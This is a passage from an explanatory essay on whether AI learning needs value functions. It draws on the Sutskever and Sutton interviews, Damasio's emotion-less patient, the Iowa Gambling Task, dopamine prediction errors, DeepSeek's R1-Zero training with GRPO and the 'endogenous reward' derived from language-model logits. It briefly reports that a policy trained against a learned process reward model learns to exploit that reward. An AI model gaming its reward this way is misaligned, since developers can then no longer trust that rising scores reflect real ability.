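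He put more weight on mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them quickly and reliably, so he suspects that they "might just have better machine learning, period". He has opinions about the underlying principle but told Patel that circumstances made it hard to discuss them, so outsiders have no mechanism to examine.

### Emotions as a built-in guide

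Sutskever also suggested that emotions shape the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded. He said emotions are fairly simple, which may explain why they still work in a world so unlike the one in which they evolved. But they sometimes mislead people. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide for people surrounded by food.

This conflates reward with value, which in reinforcement learning is a prediction of future reward. The pain of touching a hot stove is a negative reward, which evolution can fix in advance. The fear a child feels as their hand approaches the stove is a prediction of that pain, and the child has to learn it for stoves. Evolution might therefore have supplied the rewards and a few general fears, and left most of the value function to be learned.

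Even the rewards are hard to explain. Sutskever can imagine how a genome could connect a good smell to the brain's dopamine neurons, but it is much less clear how a genome could make people care about their social standing, which depends on complicated judgements by much of the brain. He considered whether evolution might tie this reward to a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because some children have half their brain surgically removed and all the usual regions still develop in the remaining half.

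### More slowly, and with poor generalisation

Sutskever told Patel, however, that anything you can do with a value function you can also do without one, "just more slowly". He thinks the more fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He also described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He gave two possible explanations, neither of which involves a missing value function. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, and developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

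Learning "more slowly" can mean taking decades, though. An agent that made ten thousand attempts at a day-long task, one after another, would need about 27 years. A developer can shorten this for a coding problem by running thousands of copies at once, but can't do the same with a particular company. For work that can't be repeated thousands of times, a large enough gain in efficiency determines whether an agent can learn it at all.

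When Patel asked whether a sense like this might come implicitly from pretraining, Sutskever also conceded, "I think it could," adding only that this wasn't "100% obvious".

Sutton is unlikely to agree, since he thinks text prediction gives a system no goal to make progress towards. Both men think a system should keep learning on the job, and Sutskever imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. They also agree that current methods generalise poorly. But a value function is an essential part of Sutton's agent, whereas Sutskever treats it mainly as a way to use computation more productively. Showing that next-token prediction produces good value estimates would answer much of Sutskever's doubt about value functions, but most of Sutton's objection would remain because the deployed model still wouldn't change when something unexpected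 happened.

### The patient in Sutskever's story

As evidence that emotion is important, Sutskever recalled reading about a man left without any feelings by a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever didn't name the patient. The most likely candidate is "Elliot", the subject of *A Modern Phineas Gage* (Damasio, 1994), a chapter in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's book *Descartes' Error*. Elliot had a tumour the size of a small orange pressing on his frontal lobes, rather than a stroke or an accident, and surgeons removed it along with the damaged brain tissue. Before the illness he had been a successful businessman. Afterwards he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put all his savings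 into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, and divorced twice.

The socks don't appear in that chapter. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, describe a patient called E.V.R. whose history and test results match Elliot's so closely that he is almost certainly the same man. E.V.R. spent entire days shaving and washing his hair, and couldn't buy small items without thoroughly comparing brands and prices. Sutskever may also have been thinking of another of Damasio's patients, who, according to Discover's *thinking faster*, spent most of half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment.

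E.V.R. had a verbal IQ of 120 and scored 140 on a standard memory scale. Elliot passed even the tests that usually reveal frontal-lobe damage. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him a series of social problems, such as how to placate a spouse after breaking a flowerpot. Elliot thought of as many solutions as healthy people and was better at considering consequences. At the end of one session, after coming up with plenty of workable options, he said he "still wouldn't know what to do!"

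Damasio noticed that in nearly all these tasks, Elliot had to describe options but not choose between them. The situations also did not change, whereas in life every choice brings a response that requires another choice.

Elliot told his own story without any sign of distress. He said that topics that had once stirred strong emotion no longer caused any reaction, though his relatives reported rare, brief flashes of anger. Damasio suspected that this coldness kept Elliot from assigning different values to different options, which made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". Damasio's group later studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all of them had flat emotions and made poor decisions.

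This pattern doesn't show that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions, because the same injury could have caused both separately. Damasio also considered that Elliot may have had a subtle defect of working memory and couldn't hold the options in mind long enough to choose. And an inability to value some options above others explains the afternoon Elliot lost to sorting documents better than it explains his bankruptcy, where he did make a choice, against his friends' advice.

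### Four decks of cards

Damasio's explanation became known as the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is an emotional signal, such as a gut feeling, that a person has learned from experience to associate with the likely outcome of a choice. It can discourage or encourage the choice, whether or not the person is aware of it. Because the association is learned, a somatic marker resembles a value estimate more than an instinct.

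In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe the card game they used to test the idea. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

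| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250, on the ninth card | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who kept a running average for deck B would value it at $100 a card after eight draws and about −$39 after nine.

During the game, the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person is emotionally aroused. Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks. Their skin conductance also began to rise in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and according to Bechara and colleagues, this happened before they could say which decks were bad. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most affected in Elliot, showed no such rise and kept choosing badly. Several worked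 out which decks were bad but continued to draw from them.

The patients did respond after a card brought a win or a loss. In reinforcement learning terms, they still reacted to rewards but showed no sign of predicting them. This is the best support in the gambling studies for Sutskever's comparison of emotions to a value function.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players were relying on hidden feelings. The original experiment had asked players open questions, such as how they felt about the game, which can easily miss what people know. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. The second group's answers showed that students who chose well nearly always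 knew enough to explain their choices. The students identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because they were still exploring.

Another possible explanation for the skin responses is uncertainty or excitement. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that made the good decks more variable instead. Players then showed larger responses before drawing from the good decks, although they preferred those decks. Skin conductance alone can't show whether a feeling is good or bad.

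Maia and McClelland think the patients have trouble with reversals. The bad decks look better at first, so a player has to abandon a choice that used to pay. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks lost their early advantage. Maia and McClelland (2005) report that the patients then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients had been unable to assign values to the decks at all, the new order shouldn't have helped them.

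Bechara and colleagues reply that people need an emotional "stop" signal to abandon an old choice, so the patients' trouble with reversals is compatible with their hypothesis. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner and more often than other players. One analysis they cite found that the patients' choices depended on the latest result rather than the whole record. A value function updated with a very large step size $\alpha$ would behave similarly, since each new result would almost erase the effect of earlier ones.

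Maia and McClelland's case seems stronger, mainly because of the rearranged cards. Their case weakens the idea that bodily feelings guide choice more than it weakens the idea that the brain computes values. On their account, the ventromedial cortex can still influence choices through its direct connections to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, without first producing a reaction in the body. They claim only that the evidence doesn't require somatic markers, not that they have disproved them.

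### Dopamine and surprise

Better evidence for learned values in the brain comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys closely resembled a TD error (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived and didn't react to a fully expected one. *An Imperfect Dopaminergic Error Signal Can Drive Temporal-Difference Learning* describes how the burst of firing moved from the reward to a signal that was repeatedly paired with it. If the reward then failed to come, firing dropped at the moment it was due.

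Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the animal's value estimates are all 0. Once it has learned the connection, the light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, and the TD errors are:

| Event | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

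Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. A rat that knows a tone predicts food normally learns little about a light presented with the tone, because the food is no surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work by Steinberg and colleagues, who used light-controlled stimulation to make dopamine neurons fire and found that this was enough to make rats learn about the new cue. Other researchers inhibited the neurons and produced the effects of a disappointment.

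The theory has needed revisions since 1997. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) already described the signal as varied in many respects, and many dopamine neurons don't behave like a TD error at all. In one part of the brain, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, which looks more like value itself than an error. A modest change to the TD model can account for that, but it is harder to explain why dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, or why dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. One proposal is that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of what will happen as well as how good it will be. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account substantially or to abandon it.

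If that proposal is right, the brain's teaching signal would help train Sutton's transition model as well as his value function. The dopamine work still gives good reason to think that animals learn from changes in expected reward before the final outcome arrives. But it doesn't establish that emotions supply those expectations, and experiments with simple cues and rewards don't show that the same mechanism can guide a career or a company. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the term "dopamine neurons" for units that seem to carry a similar signal.

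### From a patient to a machine

Elliot resembles a model that does well on tests and badly at work, but his case is weak evidence about what the model lacks. An injury to an adult brain shows what that brain had come to depend on, and a system with a different design may not depend on the same thing.

Elliot's case may not apply to language models. If Damasio is right, Elliot had to compare how his options felt, and couldn't choose well when they all felt much the same. But a policy can assign a high probability to a good action without scoring the alternatives, as AlphaGo Zero's network did when it played without lookahead. Value estimates had helped to train that network, but it didn't need them to choose a move. Elliot's case is therefore about how a system makes decisions, whereas Sutskever's argument about long attempts is about how a system learns.

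People who suffered the damage before they had learned much might be a closer comparison for learning. Loring and Meador describe two patients who suffered prefrontal injuries before the age of 16 months. As adults, they behaved worse than people who suffered similar injuries later in life. Unlike E.V.R., they couldn't give sensible answers to social questions, presumably because they had never learned them. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the damaged regions help people acquire social knowledge as well as use it. Language models can answer such questions well after learning from text, so they evidently acquire the knowledge in another way.

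The gap between knowing and doing is the part of Elliot's case that best applies to language models. He could predict the consequences of an action and still choose badly, and some of the gamblers drew from decks that they knew were bad. Sutskever's coding model, whose output acknowledges one mistake and then repeats an earlier one, looks similar, although the cause may be quite different. If a value probe found an accurate estimate of success in a model's activations, it would show that the model contains the kind of information Elliot still had. To show that the model also uses this estimate to make choices, an ability Elliot lost, researchers would have to change the estimate and see whether the model's choices change too.

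## The view that imitation followed by graded practice is enough

Patel's side of the argument with Sutton is one that many people who build language models share. They think a model has to be right some of the time before reward can teach it anything. Imitating human text gets it that far, and graded practice then strengthens whatever worked. Patel is a podcaster and says he isn't an AI researcher, but he developed the argument carefully in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek has published training results that make it possible to check parts of it.

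### Getting some answers right

Reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 1.6% chance of getting a problem right at least once in sixteen tries, and a lucky guess contains no reasoning to reinforce. A model that solves the problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in sixteen tries, and each success usually comes with a worked solution.

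DeepSeek started with a pretrained network that averaged that 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained this network into a model called R1-Zero without first showing it worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded right answers and correct formatting. Training took 32 problems at a time for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. By the end, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Its attempts had also grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

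*DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the success to pretraining. The pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the network could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. The team's first experiments, on networks with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights), failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. Networks of 32 billion parameters and up did improve. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a different 7-billion-parameter network built for mathematics, reached 22.3% on the same contest after about 10,000 updates, while the conventionally trained version scored 7.9%. This fits Patel's argument, although the networks differed in more than their training text.

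Patel concedes that a graded attempt teaches a model only about one bit, even if the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long. This weakness of graded practice is also a good reason to imitate first. R1-Zero's right-or-wrong verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits, for a network of 671 billion parameters. In pretraining, a single token carries 2 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and DeepSeek's pretraining text had 14.8 trillion tokens.

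AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples in a similar number of games, but its search gave it a training target for every move as well as the game's result. When each attempt gets only a single grade, practice seems better suited to selecting and sharpening abilities the model learned in pretraining, though researchers disagree about whether it also adds new ones.

### Fossil fuel and boiled milk

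Sutton complained that text contains no ground truth. Patel accepts this for the sake of argument and asks whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later, which he thinks it obviously does. He points again to the Olympiad gold medals, and to models trained with reinforcement learning that can write whole working applications, and says developers couldn't have achieved either from scratch. He says objecting to imitation because it isn't the final goal is like telling someone pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because you want to serve it cold.

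Patel borrows another comparison from Sutskever, who likened pretraining text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but no civilisation could have got from water wheels to solar panels without it. Patel reads the Go results the same way, arguing that AlphaGo's human games did no serious harm and mattered less as training grew.

The claim that nobody could have reached these results from scratch is plausible, given how little information each verdict carries, but Patel cites no experiment that tested it. His argument also depends on the data doing no lasting harm. DeepSeek's researchers had a milder version of Sutton's worry that it does. They skipped human worked solutions because these often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn, and because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

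The later model, R1, did get such examples, made by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural human style. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad where R1-Zero had scored 88.1%. On competitive programming problems, R1's rating was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. R1 also had other kinds of further training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the examples, but they show little sign of the lock-in that Sutton predicts.

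Imitating another model can work very well. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to copy R1's outputs, using 800,000 samples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size trained through practice for over 10,000 steps reached only 47.0%. But imitation needs good examples, and R1 had learned to produce them through practice.

Patel's argument that the two kinds of learning aren't distinct is less successful. He calls imitation "short horizon RL", with episodes one token long and a reward in proportion to how well the model predicted the token. Wu and colleagues' rewriting of cross-entropy supports the one-token episodes but reverses the reward, which is largest for tokens the model thought unlikely. Sutton cares about the later consequences of an action, which a one-token episode doesn't include.

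Patel thinks the recipe is incomplete. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he grants that models learn nothing during deployment, where most of their computing power is used, and that people build the practice problems. He suggests giving a model a tool for fine-tuning itself, so that the reward for solving a long task would also teach it what to study. He is agnostic about whether this would work, and says researchers have told him that simply training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well. His disagreement with Sutton is mostly about what should come first, since he expects that if language models do reach human-level intelligence first, the successors they build will follow Sutton's vision.

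### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the same interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) and took a position somewhere between the two. He agrees with Sutton that animals don't do supervised learning. An animal may watch a demonstration, but nobody moves its muscles for it. He thinks the closest equivalent for a language model would be to show it a worked example, set it a similar problem and reward a correct answer, which is already reinforcement learning. He also agrees that people are involved at every stage of building a language model, so it is a poor example of the general, self-sufficient methods that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends.

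But he isn't convinced by the two usual examples of how a system could learn everything from experience, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero mastered Go, which he considers a simple, closed world, in essence a harder tic-tac-toe. Animals don't start from nothing, because evolution has prepared their brains. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because we can't rerun evolution but do have a great many documents.

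The zebra is good evidence that animals are not blank slates, but it is weaker support for pretraining on text. Evolution kept the brains of animals that survived, so consequences shaped those brains from the start, while pretraining rewards a network for matching documents. A genome also holds far less information than pretraining text. A mammal's has about three billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte and far too little to set every connection in a brain. Much of what the zebra inherits may be a body plan, some reflexes and a good way of learning, and text may not be a substitute for that way of learning.

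Karpathy calls language models "ghosts", imperfect statistical replicas of what people have written. He says more practice might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. He puts "double digit percent uncertainty" on all this. He doesn't find Sutton's temporal-difference account of the ten-year startup compelling, and thinks people use something other than reinforcement learning to pursue such aims. He also criticizes graded practice. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), an interview with Patel from the same month, he argued that reinforcement learning is terrible but that everything else is much worse.

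### One mark for every token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which its researchers had devised as a simpler and cheaper alternative to PPO. For each problem $q$, the current model writes a group of $G$ attempts, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

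This is the attempt's advantage, measured in standard deviations. The training program adjusts the weights to increase the average, over problems and groups, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

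Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the rewards.

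GRPO does contain a kind of value estimate. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) points out that, with enough attempts, the group's mean reward estimates the value of the starting state with no extra computation. In the example, the estimate is 0.25 for the starting state, before the model has written anything. GRPO has no estimate for any later point in an attempt, so it can't detect that an attempt went well for three pages and then went wrong.

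The group partly makes up for this. If four kinds of step appear in the eight attempts as follows, we can add up the advantages that each kind receives.

| Step | Right attempts containing it (of 2) | Wrong attempts containing it (of 6) | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful substitution | 2 | 2 | +2.31 |
| Restating the problem | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Dropped minus sign | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |
| Pointless detour | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |

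The useful substitution gets net positive credit even though two of the attempts that used it failed. Restating the problem makes no difference and gets no net credit. The detour gets false credit because it happened to occur in a successful attempt, but similar detours will occur in failed attempts in other groups, and most of the false credit will cancel out. The steps don't have to be worded identically for this to work, since all the attempts come from one network and an update that makes one substitution more likely tends to make similar ones more likely too.

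Averaging is slow, however, because halving the noise takes about four times as many attempts. This is practical when an attempt takes a few minutes of computing and a program checks the answer. But even DeepSeek had trouble in software engineering, where *DeepSeek-R1* says slow evaluation kept the team from using much reinforcement learning. R1 outscored DeepSeek's ordinary chat model by less on a benchmark of real software bugs (49.2% to 42.0%) than on AIME (79.8% to 39.2%).

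### What DeepSeek tried and gave up

DeepSeek did try to get feedback on unfinished attempts. One method was a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties with this method. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, when a learned model supplies the reward, the policy learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. The team found such models good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

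The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, the lookahead method AlphaZero used. The researchers had the model break its answers into parts and used a pretrained value network to guide the search. They then repeatedly trained both the policy and the value network on the results. This loop kept improving play in Go, but it stalled with the language model. A Go position offers a few hundred moves at most, while a language model may have 100,000 or more tokens to choose from, so there are at least $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. The team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck in local optima. The value network guided every step of the search, and it was hard to train one that was fine-grained enough.

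These are one team's reports of what it couldn't get to work, with few numbers, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns readers not to conclude that the methods can't work. The search did improve answers when the value network was trained in advance and then kept fixed. But the team couldn't get the policy and the value network to improve each other, as Sutton's and Sutskever's hopes require.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for doing without PPO's critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It must also predict the final score from a partial answer, which is hard because a model that reasons at length often contradicts what it wrote earlier. In DeepSeek's small comparison, PPO came close to GRPO only after the team turned off bootstrapping, which reduced the critic to a baseline.

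Patel put the second reason to Sutskever, who blamed it on too little faith in deep learning. Sutskever has a point, because a value is an average over everything the model might do next, including changing its mind, so later revisions don't make it any less well defined. If a model drops a minus sign but goes on to catch the mistake and succeed 70% of the time, the value at that point is 0.7. A critic would have to learn how often this particular model catches its mistakes, and relearn it as training changes the model, which is difficult but no stranger than other things neural networks learn. But a critic still costs money to train, and a team with a fixed budget could share Sutskever's optimism and still get better results by spending the money on more attempts.

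### Would a perfect critic help?

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, also trained a reasoning model without a value network, using the average reward of the sampled attempts as the baseline. One reason was efficiency. The other, which would apply even if the value network were perfect, was that a value function penalises wrong steps, but a model may need to take wrong steps in training to learn how to recover from them. Grading only the final answer allows this because it rewards the whole attempt if the model reaches the right answer.

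Suppose a model's chance of success starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, rises to 0.8 when the model corrects it, and reaches 1 with a right answer. The TD errors are −0.3, +0.6 and +0.2. A method that uses only the final verdict, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gives all three steps +0.5, so it encourages the mistake as well as the correction. The TD errors discourage the mistake, but they also give the correction more credit than the verdict would.

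So an accurate critic doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to recover, but it could leave the model with fewer mistakes to practise on. That would matter if the model learns from easy training problems how to handle the false starts that are unavoidable on hard ones. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* uses an attempt of the same kind, a mistake followed by a recovery, to argue the opposite case, that values for each token let training improve the specific part that went wrong. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

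### What the recipe has achieved

The best argument for the recipe is its results. In January 2025, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. Some of those problems might have leaked into the training text, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 contest, which took place after R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, while human contestants averaged about 41%. Later that year, language models achieved the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad that Patel cited against Sutton.

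The lack of intermediate feedback ought to hurt models most on long tasks, but they have improved quickly there too. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy said the newer models were more coherent over long stretches and could work through large tasks. This is one programmer's impression, but he is an expert who had argued only months earlier that models were missing several powerful ideas.

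Success on this scale makes it hard to maintain that models can't get far in mathematics or programming by starting from human text. It is much weaker evidence about value functions, because the leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all train their models to imitate text and then have them practise with rewards, but don't publish whether that practice includes a critic.

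R1 is more informative because DeepSeek published its method. R1 matched o1 on AIME without a critic, so a critic wasn't necessary for that level of competition mathematics. No developer has published comparable details about the coding agents of 2026, and an undisclosed value function may explain some of the agents' persistence on long tasks.

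## The view that next-token prediction already learns a value function

Sutskever conceded to Patel that pretraining might give a model a value function implicitly. Some researchers go further and say it always does, because one can read a language model's output as values without training anything new. The mathematics behind this claim is short and correct, but it is harder to say what the values measure.

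### From probabilities to values

An agent that only maximises reward always takes the best action, so its behaviour reveals which action is best but not by how much. Researchers often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In state $s$, the agent then chooses its probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

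The first sum is the expected return. The second part is the entropy bonus, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the bonus counts relative to reward. Researchers call these Q-values "soft" because they include future bonuses as well as future rewards.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. Raising $\pi(a \mid s)$ changes the total at a rate of $Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) - \tau$. If that rate were higher for one action than for another, the agent could gain by moving more probability to it. Under the best policy the rate must therefore be the same for every action, which means that $Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is a single number for the whole state. That number is the soft value, $V(s)$:

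$$\tau \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

So the best policy is proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$. Because the probabilities sum to 1, we also get $V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

The last layer of a language model works the same way. It computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, exponentiates each logit, and divides by the total to get probabilities. This is the formula above with logits in place of $Q/\tau$. One can therefore call the logits Q-values, which makes the model the best possible policy for whatever reward they imply.

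Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) concluded in *From r to Q* that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they warned that the reward might not be smooth or well behaved. They were studying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without first building a reward model.

"From r to Q*" also looks for signs of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. It scores each token by how much more probable DPO made it. In one summary, about a job offer, the salary was changed from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The false details got low scores and the other tokens' scores hardly changed, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This is a hand-picked example, and the original post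 would make a $250,000 salary an unlikely continuation anyway. DPO also uses human preferences, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from predicting text alone.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made the claim about next-token prediction itself. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and works back to a reward that would explain it. The Bellman equation says that the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. A token can lead to only one next state, $s'$, so without discounting one can turn the equation round:

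$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Li, Xu and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. Computing it takes no extra training, because $Q$ and $V$ both come from the logits. When we add up the rewards for a complete answer, the values at all the intermediate points cancel:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \tau \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

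The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so ranking answers by total endogenous reward gives the same order as ranking them by the probability the model assigns them.

This works better than one might expect. Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with networks trained specifically as reward models. The scores are percentages, and guessing would give about 50.

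| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Asking the same Qwen model if the answer is correct | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model (340 billion) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |

The endogenous reward matched the specialised models overall because it did very well on chat. In maths and code, where an answer can be objectively right, it did worse than both and only a little better than guessing. On the benchmark's hardest comparisons it scored 49.4%. The Qwen model had also been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) after pretraining, so its good results on chat may not come from pretraining.

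The reward also changed with the instructions. The model agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time when given a prompt for the academic domain, but only 30.4% of the time when given one for entertainment. This is useful if a developer wants a judge that follows instructions, but it means the model doesn't have one fixed standard of a good answer.

Li, Xu and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, although its AIME score rose only from 19.0% to 20.4%. They also give a theoretical reason to expect a gain. When a model imitates text, one mistake can lead to a context unlike those it learned from, where it makes more mistakes, so the bound on its total error grows with the square of the answer's length. For a model trained on the endogenous reward, the bound grows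 only in proportion to the length.

The theorem assumes that whoever wrote the training text acted almost optimally for the true reward. It also allows only one round of improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that produced it.

### When the popular answer is wrong

Suppose a collection of text contains the same question many times, and a popular error follows it nine times as often as the correct answer does. A model that learns this text perfectly gives the error a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.1. The error's soft Q-value is therefore higher than the correct answer's by $\tau \log 9$, or about 2.2 times the temperature.

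| Answer | Probability | Soft Q-value, compared with the correct answer | Q-value if the reward is 1 for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular error | 0.9 | $+2.2\tau$ | 0 |
| Correct answer | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Both columns of Q-values are valid, but the soft Q-values are based on a reward for resembling the text, while those in the last column are based on a reward for being right. When Sutskever says that a value function could signal that a model is on the wrong track, he means one based on being right, which the derivation does not provide.

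Training on the endogenous reward would make this model worse. Suppose the training also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, with a weight equal to the temperature $\tau$. The best policy then multiplies each original probability by $\exp(r/\tau)$, which here squares the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the error's probability rises from 90% to almost 99%. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false.

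If the correct answer had been the popular one, the same training would have raised the model's accuracy from 90% to almost 99%. This could explain the gains in mathematics, because a model that usually uses the right method but sometimes departs from it will improve if training makes its most probable answers more probable. Li, Xu and colleagues give an example in which the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. They compared the trained model only with the original, so their experiment can't distinguish this sharpening from a real ability to judge mathematics.

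### Every policy is optimal for something

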